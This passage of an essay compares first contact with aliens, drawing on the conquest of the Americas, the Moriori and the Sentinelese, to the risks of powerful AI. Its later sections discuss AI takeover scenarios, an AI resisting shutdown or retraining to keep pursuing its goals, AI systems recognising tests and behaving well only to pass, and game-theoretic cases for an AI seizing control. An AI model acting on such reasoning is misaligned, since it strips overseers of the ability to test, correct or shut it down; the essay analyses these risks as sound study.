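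The deaths probably can't be divided neatly between disease and mistreatment, because each made the other worse. Suppose six epidemics struck in a century and each killed a third of the population. If the survivors never recovered their numbers, about 9% of the original population would be left, close to Koch and colleagues' figure. If they grew by 1% a year throughout, 24% would be left. With 60.5 million people at the start, the difference is about 9 million. So a conquest that prevented recovery, by sending farmers to the mines and splitting up families, could leave the population that much smaller even if the soldiers never killed anyone.

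The deaths from disease were a side effect. Most colonists wanted workers and would have been richer without the epidemics. The soldiers who destroyed the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, intended to kill its defenders. Deaths from forced labour fall in between, because the overseers wanted gold rather than deaths but carried on when they could see that people were dying.

The case is also a problem for the argument that a patient thief keeps its victims alive because they are productive. Colonists on Hispaniola worked the Taíno so hard that they helped destroy their own workforce within a few decades, and then brought in enslaved Africans. Restraint would have benefited the colony as a whole, but a colonist who hoped to get rich quickly and go home had little reason to practise it. The colonists were impatient and could replace their workers, the two conditions under which the argument fails.

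Technology was only part of the reason the Spaniards defeated the Aztecs. Sagan describes 400 Europeans and their native allies using guns, horses and iron to defeat a civilisation of a million people. The allies numbered in the tens of thousands and had their own grievances against the Aztecs, and smallpox reached Tenochtitlan before the final siege. Sagan estimates the technological gap at "perhaps a few centuries". A civilisation a million years ahead of us wouldn't need local allies, so in this respect the comparison with Columbus may understate how outmatched we would be.

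The comparison with the Americas is probably too pessimistic in another respect. European diseases were deadly there because they were already adapted to human bodies. Microbes from another planet would have evolved in different hosts, perhaps with different chemistry, and a radio message can't carry any. European conquest also brought brutality, exploitation and severe famines to India, but Indians had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, and their population did not collapse. India may therefore be a better guide than the Americas to the effects of conquest without new diseases.

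### The French and the Tlingit

Sagan's peaceful example took place in July 1786, when the French explorer La Pérouse anchored in Lituya Bay in Alaska. The local Tlingit people told the story for a century afterwards. In their account, they took the ships for the raven god, who could turn anyone who looked at him to stone. A nearly blind old warrior then volunteered to paddle out and found that the crew were men. The two sides traded furs for iron. The Tlingit bargained hard and stole what they could, including uniforms from under the officers' pillows. La Pérouse grumbled and thought little of their society, but he did not retaliate, and he left after restocking his ships.

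*Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), an episode of Sagan's television series *Cosmos*, attributes the different outcomes of La Pérouse's expedition and Cortés's expedition to Mexico to what the visitors wanted. La Pérouse sought knowledge and had orders to treat people with respect, while Cortés sought gold and had no such orders.

The French were not generally kinder than the Spaniards. In the same decade, French colonists in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, held several hundred thousand Africans in slavery because sugar was very profitable. The government that ordered respect in Alaska also protected slavery in the Caribbean, so an outsider who had met only La Pérouse would have badly misjudged how France treated weaker societies.

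After La Pérouse's visit, Russian fur traders fought the Tlingit at Sitka in 1802 and 1804, and the US Navy shelled the village of Angoon in 1882. These later arrivals wanted to stay, or to control the people who lived there. If each new group of visitors has a 90% chance of behaving well, the chance that ten groups in a row will do so is 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A peaceful first contact is therefore limited evidence about what follows, particularly if less considerate visitors learn from it where to go.

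### The Moriori in 1835

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had outlawed killing long before they were invaded. Under a law they traced to a leader called Nunuku, two men could fight but had to stop when one drew blood. The Moriori had the same Polynesian ancestors as the Māori of New Zealand. The historian Michael King told the story of the Moriori in *Moriori* (1989).

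In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed on the Chatham Islands with guns. About 1,700 Moriori lived there. Some of the younger men wanted to resist, but at a council the elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law, which forbade killing. The invaders killed roughly 300 people and enslaved the rest. Only about 100 Moriori were alive by the early 1860s, although they have many descendants today.

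The invaders mainly wanted land. New Zealand's tribes had been fighting one another with newly acquired muskets, and the invaders wanted somewhere safer and richer to live. One of them later explained that they had taken possession in accordance with their customs. Fear may have contributed, since by some accounts the invaders thought the Moriori council was planning a war. If so, they attacked partly because they misunderstood a council that had chosen peace, and much the same misunderstanding drives a Hobbesian trap.

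The most doubtful step in Sagan's argument is that people who live at peace with one another will also be peaceful towards strangers. The Moriori give this some support, because they applied their ban on killing even to invaders. But they were the weaker side, so we can't tell how they would have behaved if they had had the guns. They had also stayed at home, while their invaders came across the sea from a society at war. The same selection effect could make the aliens we meet more aggressive than average. But this is only one case, and plenty of peaceful traders have crossed seas too.

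### Peoples whom governments leave alone

Some governments now choose not to contact isolated peoples. Brazil adopted this policy in 1987 under the explorer Sydney Possuelo. His agency had previously sought out isolated groups to protect them from settlers, but so many people died of disease after these contacts that Possuelo concluded it was safer to guard their land and stay away. Scientific American's *Alien horror* recommends his expeditions to anyone curious about what first contact is like.

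India does the same for the Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal and usually drive off strangers with arrows. The government forbids anyone to go within about five kilometres of the island. When the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India did not punish them and gave up trying to recover his body. The British were less careful when they ruled the island. In 1880 one of their officers carried off six Sentinelese, two of whom soon died.

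India's treatment of the Sentinelese is the best historical evidence that values can improve in a way that protects the weak. India today is much stronger relative to the Sentinelese than Britain was in 1880, yet it treats them far better, even though they can't threaten it and have nothing to trade. Earth has, on a small scale, something close to Newman and Sagan's "Codex Galactica", under which advanced civilisations leave inhabited planets alone.

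It helps that the policy takes up so little land. The Sentinelese's island covers about 60 square kilometres, in a country of more than 3 million. Brazil gives up a larger share, about 1% of the country, for the Javari Valley, which is home to many isolated groups. An alien civilisation would give up far less by leaving us our planet and our share of sunlight. But governments adopted these policies only after settlers had taken most of the land they wanted. Governments also struggle to enforce them, and illegal loggers, miners and fishermen still enter the Javari. A well-meaning alien government might have the same trouble with its own people.

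| Contact | What the stronger side wanted | What happened to the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards in the Americas, from 1492 | Gold, land, labour and converts | Collapse from disease, forced labour and war |
| La Pérouse and the Tlingit, 1786 | Knowledge, supplies and trade | Little harm during the visit |
| Māori and Moriori, 1835 | Land, perhaps with some fear | Killing and enslavement |
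| India and the Sentinelese today | To keep them safe | Little harm, as long as others stay away |

The size of the technological gap doesn't explain these outcomes. The gap was smallest between the Māori and the Moriori, who suffered terribly, and is largest between India and the Sentinelese, who have fared better. The stronger side's motives explain much more. A desire for resources played a part in both disasters and almost none in the other two cases. But we can't infer how often each outcome occurs from four contacts picked for their differences, and writers tend to remember dramatic contacts.

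### Whether humans are becoming less violent

India's restraint may be part of a wider change. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that violence of almost every kind has declined. He estimated that about 15% of people in prehistoric and other stateless societies died violently, compared with about 3% in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. Annual battle deaths per 100,000 people fell from almost 300 during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early 2000s.

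The anthropologist Brian Ferguson disputes some of these figures, arguing that the prehistoric sites Pinker used were unusually violent. A more serious objection comes from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), in which Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined wars from the past 2,000 years and found no clear trend in the time between the largest ones. They also found that the true average death toll per war is much higher than the average in the historical record, because it depends heavily on rare, enormous wars that a short record may miss.

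A simplified example shows why. Suppose every war kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than x is

√(1,000/x).

Half of all wars then kill fewer than 4,000 people, but one in ten kills more than 100,000 and one in a hundred kills more than 10 million. If we cap the deaths in each war at the world's population of about 8 billion, the average is more than 5 million, over a thousand times the median. If 40 such wars had begun since 1945, there would be a 67% chance that none of them killed more than 10 million (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), so eighty years without a third world war could be luck.

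The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He compared the number of conflicts with the number of opportunities for them, because counting wars alone can mislead when some states can't reach each other to fight. He found no long decline in this rate over the past two centuries, although states used force less often after the Cold War ended. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow into very large ones.

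These criticisms show only that the data can't yet settle whether Pinker is right about war. They have little bearing on murder, where the deaths are spread across many small events, so the long fall in Europe's murder rate is much harder to put down to luck.

Recent figures give Pinker's critics some support. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP, 2026) counted 65 armed conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. A record eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Of the 65 conflicts, 13 were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds, though *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the total at more than 255,000.

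The worldwide rate of deaths in battle is still far below that of the worst years of the last century. Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths, which implies a worldwide total of roughly 153,000. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is about 1.9 per 100,000, higher than in the early 2000s but only about a fifteenth of the rate during the Korean War.

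Most of this evidence concerns wars between opponents who can fight back. A superior agent's attack on humanity would most closely resemble what Uppsala University calls one-sided violence, the deliberate killing of civilians. Such violence killed about 76,500 people in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before, largely because of massacres around the Sudanese city of El Fasher. A single year does not establish a trend, but it shows that attacks on defenceless people still happen.

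Turchin attributes the decline in violence to cooperation within larger groups. If he is right, even a real decline might not extend to outsiders. He adds that throughout history, wars between culturally different peoples have been much more likely to end in atrocities than wars between similar ones. If that pattern extends beyond humans, a meeting between species would be the most dangerous kind.

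The abolition of slavery is more encouraging, because it shows that a powerful society can make large sacrifices for weak outsiders. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. The main beneficiaries were Africans, who had no votes in Britain and no means of forcing it to act. But Britain's moral progress on slavery did not carry over to other questions. In the same period, it conquered much of India and went to war with China to protect its opium trade.

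### Caballero's estimate, step by step

Caballero used the human record to estimate the chance that a message to another planet reaches an invader. The estimate is the 5.5 in a trillion given earlier, and it comes from the following steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that have invaded another since 1915 | 51 of 195 | 26% |
| Humanity's "probability of invasion" today | Weighted shares of invasions, added up and divided by 195 | 0.028% |
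| The same for a civilisation with far more energy | A twentieth of today's figure | 0.0014% |
| Malicious civilisations in the galaxy | 15,785 × 0.000014 | 0.22 |
| Chance that one message reaches an invader | 0.22 ÷ 40 billion | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² |

As a percentage, the last figure is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰%, but Caballero's preprint gives 5.52 × 10⁻⁸%. Entering 0.0014% into the last calculation as 0.0014 instead of 0.000014 would produce the preprint's number.

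The slip affects his comparison with asteroids. He wrote that the risk from a message is about two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, smaller than the risk of a planet-killing impact, which he put at 1 in 100 million a year. His printed figure is 18 times smaller, and the corrected figure is about 1,800 times smaller. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2025 still has "two orders of magnitude", which does not match the corrected figure.

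The comparison also mixes a yearly risk from asteroids with a risk per message, which is spread over however long an invader takes to arrive. With the corrected figure, messaging about 1,800 new planets a year would add as much risk each year as the asteroids do. According to Vice's *There Are 4 ‘Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations’ in Milky Way, Researcher Estimates*, Caballero calculated that we could send 18,000 messages before the danger equalled that of a smaller asteroid able to cause a global catastrophe. Correcting the slip raises that number to 1.8 million.

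The four civilisations in Vice's headline come from the 0.028% figure, since 15,785 × 0.00028 = 4.42. Caballero told the magazine that he left this number out of his paper because it describes civilisations at humanity's present level, which couldn't travel here and so couldn't invade.

A much larger problem is that the 0.028% can't be the probability of an invasion, because it is calculated from each country's shares of invasions and military spending, and those shares stay the same if every country doubles its invasions. In a world of two countries that spend the same on their armies and have each invaded the other once, each contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and dividing the total of 0.5 by two gives 25%. The result would still be 25% if they had invaded each other a thousand times.

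The first row of the table suggests a simpler measure, since it shows that 26% of countries have invaded anyone in the past century or so. If we treat a civilisation as a typical country and use 26% in place of 0.0014%, we get about 4,100 malicious civilisations and a risk of about 1 in 10 million per message. A single message would then be about ten times as dangerous as a year of planet-killing asteroids. This estimate is also poor, because many of those invasions were small and a country isn't a species. But it is based on the same history as the first estimate and is almost 19,000 times higher.

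Both results are small mainly because so few planets in the model have civilisations. If a message reaches a civilisation, the chance that the civilisation is an invader is 0.0014% by one method and 26% by the other. The human record does not support either estimate strongly enough to rule out the other.

The reduction from 0.028% to 0.0014% assumes that invasions will keep becoming rarer, by about 1.1% a year. If Cirillo, Taleb and Braumoeller are right, we can't be confident that this trend exists, and without it the risk is 20 times higher. *Malicious aliens and why Caballero's estimates about them should be rejected* (2022) objects more generally that Caballero's method relies on questionable hypotheses and leaves out important parameters.

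The 2025 version also estimates the IQ of an advanced civilisation, applies the correlation between intelligence and aggression in humans, and finds a negligible probability of attack. But that correlation comes from comparing individual people, most of whom live under laws that punish violence. Wars of conquest are different because they take planning and cooperation, and clever people often lead them. Extending the correlation to minds far beyond the human range also assumes that greater intelligence brings better values, which is the claim in dispute.

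Caballero acknowledged to Vice that we don't know how extraterrestrials think, and that they might lack our empathy or be more inclined to psychopathic behaviour.

### How much one species can show

Humanity is a sample of one, so it is weak evidence about how other species would behave. Suppose we start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the share of technological species that would harm a weaker one. If we then count humans as harmful, Bayes' rule raises the expected share from 50% to 67%, but there is still a 95% chance that the true share lies anywhere between 16% and 99%. If we instead count humans as harmless because of how India treats the Sentinelese, the expected share falls to 33%, with a 95% range of 1% to 84%.

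Adding more human societies barely narrows the range of plausible estimates for other species. Spaniards, Māori and Tlingit have the same evolved emotions and much the same needs, so even a thousand contacts between human groups are observations of one species. They are strong evidence of how humans behave in different circumstances, but very weak evidence of how often other species would behave the same way.

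Human history covers only one species, but that is enough to refute the claims that any society able to cross an ocean must be kind to those it finds there and that the strong always destroy the weak. It also shows several of the mechanisms in this debate at work. Conquerors have killed for resources and out of fear, and have spread disease without meaning to. Governments have also protected people who had no power over them.

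Contacts between human groups also lack the most unusual feature of meeting aliens, which is that aliens would not be human. How people treat other intelligent animals may be a closer comparison. Sagan thought we should learn to communicate with whales before trying to talk to aliens. Fin whales call at a very low pitch that carries a long way under water. He reported that they could once hear one another over about 10,000 kilometres, but that noise from ships had cut this to a few hundred. The shipping companies were not hostile to whales and mostly did not know they were disrupting the whales' communication, so this is an unusually clear case of harm by indifference.

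Whalers knowingly killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century for oil, meat and other products. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and several species have since recovered. Many people supported the ban because they had come to admire whales, and recordings of humpback songs helped persuade them. By 1982, though, there were few whales left to catch, and manufacturers had found substitutes for most of what whales provided.

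## Which of these arguments hold for powerful AI

In 2010, Stephen Hawking's warning about aliens started an online debate among people who worried about artificial intelligence. Some agreed that contact could be disastrous but thought Hawking was worried about the wrong aliens. They argued that beings anything like us would have to become more cooperative and tolerant than we are before they could explore space, and would have little reason to cross many light years for Earth's resources. But such beings might build, deliberately or by accident, a machine that was extremely good at achieving a single goal and had no other goals. The standard example is a "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Such a machine would be dangerous even if its makers were as peaceful as Sagan hoped.

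A paperclip maximiser would also have a special reason to attack inhabited planets, because the inhabitants might build an equally powerful machine designed to make staples, which would compete with it for the same metal. Critics replied that a paperclip maximiser would spread in every direction whether or not it had heard from us, so sending it a message would add little to the danger. They may be right about messages, but the survival filter argument still has a problem, because the filter acts on a civilisation's members and the visitor may be something they made.

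Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be artificial. He expects AI on Earth to reach human ability, improve itself until it far exceeds us and eventually spread through the galaxy. If Earth is typical, the same should have happened elsewhere, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ago. He is extrapolating from one planet, where most of these steps haven't happened yet.

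Naudé gives two reasons to fear such an AI, the dark forest and the pressure to expand. In his version of the dark forest, Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien that hears us can ignore us, reply or strike. Ignoring us and replying are both worth 0 to the alien, while striking brings a gain because it removes a possible threat. The alien therefore strikes, and Earth should keep quiet. But this result follows from assuming that contact is worth nothing and that a strike takes no resources and never fails. An alien that valued a conversation more than the extra safety would reply.

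Naudé concludes that humanity should develop AI faster, partly to defend itself against alien AI. Yet he cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If that is roughly right, spending an extra century on making our own AI safe would use up one five-millionth of that time. He also acknowledges that his fears may reflect human psychology, and cites Gale and colleagues' suggestion that superintelligent systems might prefer to collaborate or to avoid one another.

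### An agent that starts on Earth

An AI built here would differ from one that arrived from another star, and this affects all five of the main positions.

| Position | What it assumes about aliens | Does this hold for AI built on Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors are peaceful | Travellers have lived with dangerous weapons for a long time | No, because AI is new |
| Expansion crowds others out | Resources serve most goals, and someone is in the way | Yes, and humans are in the way from the start |
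| Fear drives first strikes | Nobody can check a stranger's intentions in time | Partly: humans can test an AI, but it may expect them to switch it off |
| Retaliation and trade bring restraint | Others can hit back, or have something to offer | At first, though both may fade as AI gets stronger |
| Intelligence improves values | Minds discover moral truths and act on them | Just as uncertain, but humans can try to teach values directly |

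An AI has not passed any survival filter. It could become powerful within a few years of its creation without having shown that it can live safely alongside others. Developers' tests could partly replace the filter, because companies can retrain or withdraw systems that behave badly. Suppose half of all new systems would harm people if they had the power. If tests reject 90% of these and 10% of the harmless ones, 10% of the systems that pass are dangerous. But if half of the dangerous systems recognise the tests and pass by behaving well, the share rises to 38%. A civilisation couldn't pass Sagan's filter by pretending to be peaceful, because a nuclear war would still destroy it.

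Naudé mentions the possibility that every civilisation invents superintelligent AI and dies as a result, which would explain why we have found no aliens. But the AI would outlive its makers. If it then spread through the galaxy, as he expects, our failure to find any sign of it would be just as puzzling.

The resource motive applies to powerful AI almost unchanged, but distance no longer protects us. Naudé quotes the physicist Michael Lampton, who thinks advanced civilisations won't travel to fetch things because they will be able to make whatever they want from local matter. For an AI on Earth, that matter includes our farmland and cities. It also wouldn't leave for empty star systems, at least until it had built the industry here to reach them.

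An AI could harm us without surrounding the Sun, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If machines released about 90 times as much heat as humanity does now, they would warm the planet roughly as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Reaching that level would take about 450 years if heat output grew by 1% a year, but less than 50 if it grew by 10%. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. An AI could use them or move its factories into space, but it would have no reason to delay its growth to do so unless it cared about the climate.

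The argument from fear changes more when applied to AI. Ou's version of the dark forest holds only if messages are slow and intentions can't be verified. Humans and AI can exchange messages in seconds, in a language they share. Developers can also test the same system thousands of times in different situations, which nobody could do with an alien. But humans can at first switch an AI off, and an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid that, since it would achieve less if switched off. If humans suspect it of resisting, they have more reason to switch it off quickly.

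A much stronger AI could still have reason to fear humans. As in the staple machine example, a company that has built one superhuman system can probably build another, and the second might have different goals. In the earlier formula for unequal opponents, the stronger side's willingness to strike depended on the chance that the weaker side could destroy it. Humans might have almost no chance of defeating a superhuman AI directly, but a much better chance of building something that could. An AI could remove this danger without killing anyone, for example by taking control of the factories that make advanced chips. So fear of rivals is a stronger reason to take power from humans than to exterminate them.

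### Lethal indifference

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that superhuman AI would kill everyone in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that we would lose control of such a system by default. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. The book compares this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet foods because those foods were rich in energy, though humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI with new powers might likewise satisfy its preferences in ways its makers never intended.

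Such an AI could harm people out of indifference, without hating anyone. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to die as a side effect of its use of resources. The book's online supplement, in its *Resources for Chapter 5*, relies in particular on the claims that keeping humans around is almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly.

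The second claim matters because, as readers of Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight pointed out, even a little care might be enough to save us. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that horses lost most of their work but are still around because some people like them. An AI that liked humans enough would spare us for the same reason, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a little care from an AI would help us only if it were the right kind. People who love nature might still want to get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to change us too. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It could also hold us to the values of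 the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. These are illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI wouldn't care about us even this much.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* rejects several arguments that any clever mind would acquire human virtues, such as that an AI would have to value novelty in order to learn, or fairness in order to keep its trading partners. An agent could investigate whatever looked useful and keep its promises while that benefited it, without valuing novelty or fairness for their own sake.

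Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the book for offering almost no empirical evidence. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

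The book argues more convincingly about how things could go wrong than about how likely that is. Listing many bad ways an AI could care about humans doesn't show that each is as probable as the good one. An AI that learned the phrase "free people getting what they want" from human writing would mostly have seen it used in its ordinary sense, so it would probably know that we didn't mean a paradise for worms. But it wouldn't necessarily want what we meant. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers can examine an AI, notice that its tastes are going wrong and start again, as long as it is too weak to stop them. Nobody could do this with early humans as they evolved.

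Some researchers expect a milder outcome. Paul Christiano thinks it is plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice to us, as humans are somewhat nice to animals. But humans protect some animals in nature reserves and keep billions of others in factory farms, so an AI that treated us as we treat animals could protect us or do something far worse.

### Whether the wish to dominate has to evolve

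Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think the fear of AI confuses intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that the two go together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Animals that live in groups can gain food and mates by dominating others, so evolution gave many of them the urge to do it. LeCun and Zador argued that a machine, which has no such history, would want to rule only if someone gave it that desire. LeCun has also cited orangutans. He considers them nearly as clever as humans, but thinks they have no interest in dominating anyone because they live mostly alone.

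If this is right, several of the worst possibilities for aliens don't apply to AI. Barkow's "obligate xenophobes", for instance, hate other intelligent species because their ancestors had to fight one, but an AI has no ancestors who lived in fear of predators or enemies.

Bostrom accepts much the same premise but draws a less comforting conclusion. In *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014, reposted by Hot Air), he argues that an AI could be far less like us than a "green scaly space alien". An alien would presumably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury and offspring. A social alien might also be loyal to its group and resent those who took more than their share. An AI needn't have any of these motives. Evolution gave humans both a desire to dominate and a capacity for pity, and a mind that didn't evolve might lack both.

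Many agents without a wish to dominate would still seek power, because it helps them achieve other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Pinker and LeCun therefore have a good answer to people who expect AI to enjoy conquest, but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe an AI with no interest in ruling us.

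Even the premise is only partly true of current AI. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of jealousy, revenge and ambition, so they could pick up evolved motives from it, along with kindness. Developers also train some systems to win contests, which rewards them for beating others. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection could act on AI directly. If companies keep copying whichever systems gain the most money and influence, later systems may be better at gaining them, even if nobody asked for that.

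### Turning conflict into trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal rights for AI could make conflict less likely. They consider a moderately powerful AI that could do humanity great damage but might lose an all-out fight. Under present law, the AI is its owner's property. If it shared 40% of the goals of the company that owned it, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The AI would have reason to resist, and the police and government would take the company's side. Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little, since it would already expect to be shut down.

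In their model, each side can attack or leave the other alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. For the AI, it means permanently taking away humans' ability to interfere. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happens | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs if AI can make contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
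| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each from every trade, for as long as trade lasts |

Under present law, humans and powerful AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, although both would be better off at peace.

Giving an AI the right not to be deleted, while still letting its owner put it to work, would prevent conflict only for some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein treat this right as a transfer from humans to the AI. If humans exploit an AI that obeys, the AI gets x and humans get 5,000 − x. The AI would rather obey than fight if x is above 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone if x is below 2,000, so any x between those limits prevents conflict. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no x works, because it would have to be above 1,000 and below 999. An AI would also have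 reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that made them poorer.

They prefer to give AI the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Humans and AI couldn't just sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides would gain from every trade. If each side gains 3 units per trade, then after 1,667 trades it has earned more than 5,000, which is more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

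This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The game is now a stag hunt, like the one between civilisations in the dark forest. If the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking yields (1,000 + 5,000)/2 = 3,000 on average, while trading yields half of what trade would eventually bring. Trading is therefore risk-dominant once the expected total from trade exceeds 6,000, the value of 2,000 trades.

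Both sides must also expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth

3/(1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A chance of more than 0.06% that trade will end after each exchange has the same effect, and then no number of trades is enough. At one trade a day, both sides would have to expect trade to continue for at least another four and a half years. They would have to keep expecting this, because past profits give no reason to hold back today.

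An AI might stop expecting to gain from trade with humans as it grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer. An AI could trade for our land and computers, but only until it had bought what it wanted, so long-term trade would depend on it valuing human work. They rely on comparative advantage, which protects the weaker side only while the stronger side does better by trading than by taking. They also accept that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from us. Giving AIs property rights could bring that point sooner, by letting them build up their strength legally.

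There is evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could expect to stop needing the other within a few years. Trade also hasn't always prevented war between human powers. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

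The proposal is therefore most promising while humans and AI can seriously hurt each other and both have something to sell. If that period lasted for decades, the proposal could still be valuable, since people could use the time to learn how to make AI safer.

### Living alongside a stronger species

A more optimistic argument draws on biology, where agents with conflicting goals often settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and rarely destroy each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily among the monkeys. Humans could wipe out many jellyfish but usually swim somewhere else, and most people never think about plankton. If AI is another powerful agent with its own goals, its relations with us might follow the same pattern.

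These examples show that a difference in power needn't lead to extermination, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. The species that live alongside humans today are the ones that survived us, so the sample leaves out those that died out. Most of Australia's large animals disappeared after people arrived, though scientists still dispute how much of this was due to humans rather than the climate. Plankton have also been lucky to live in the open sea, where people don't want to build. An AI on Earth would want electricity and land that humans already use, which makes us more like the large animals than the plankton.

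Some supporters of this argument add that greater ability shouldn't make destruction more likely, because it makes both killing us and avoiding us easier. But it can still change which option is better for the AI. Suppose an AI could gain 10 units from our land, and that destroying us would take 100 units of effort while avoiding us would take 20. Destroying us would leave it 90 units worse off and avoiding us only 20, so it would avoid us. If it became ten times as capable, destroying us would take 10 units and avoiding us 2. The land would then make up for the effort of destroying us, while avoiding us would still leave the AI 2 units worse off, so destroying us would be the better option.

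In the same example, if keeping us alive were worth more than 2 units to the AI, because we were its partners or because it cared about us, it would again be better off leaving us alone. Mutual benefit is therefore a more reliable basis for peace than avoidance, because it doesn't depend on an attack being difficult.

Peaceful coexistence might also be unpleasant. Bees have benefited from pollinating crops, and pet cats no longer need to hunt. Chickens are far more numerous than their wild ancestors, but most live short lives in crowded sheds.

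### How far AI resembles an alien

People who worry about AI often compare building it to inviting an alien species to Earth. Grace Kind's *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) examines this comparison and lists the dangers such a species could pose, including pollution, disease, exploitation, pre-emptive attack and the destruction of Earth for energy. She thinks most of these are unlikely in a realistic invasion, and that deliberate torture in particular is too human an idea to expect from truly foreign beings. She also considers the comparison with AI flawed, because humans can shape an AI in ways they couldn't shape an alien civilisation.

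The comparison with aliens is still useful as a warning against assuming that another intelligent agent wants what we want. An alien's strange appearance would remind us of this, but a chatbot that talks like a friendly colleague doesn't, even though it could produce the same sentences as a kind person for quite different reasons. It also helps people imagine being the less capable side, which humans have not experienced with another species for a very long time.

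The comparison with aliens misleads mainly about how much control we have. Aliens would arrive with their characters already formed, and we would probably have no say in when they came. Humans decide which AI systems to build, what to train them on and whether to release them. AI systems also get stronger gradually, so developers can learn from mistakes with weak ones before they build strong ones. These advantages help only if developers use them, and a company racing its competitors may release a system before it has understood the previous one.

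Comparing AI to an alien invader can also draw attention away from the people who control it. An alien fleet would serve its own purposes, but an AI might obey a government or company that wanted to dominate everyone else. Its victims would then face a superior agent with ordinary human motives, and teaching it to be loyal to its owner would make things worse for them. An AI is also less likely than an alien population to contain factions that restrain one another. Copies of one system would share its flaws, and Salib and Goldstein note that millions of them would act as a single decision-maker if they had the same goals and could coordinate.

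The largest difference between powerful AI and alien civilisations may be that we can collect evidence about AI. If an AI causes no harm in 3,000 independent tests, developers can be about 95% confident that it would cause harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar situations. That would be far better evidence than anyone has about a civilisation around another star. But a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly a million harmful acts if people used the system a billion times. The tests would also provide little evidence about situations unlike them, and nobody can safely stage the most important of these, one in which the AI really could take control.

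## How today's AI systems treat others when goals conflict

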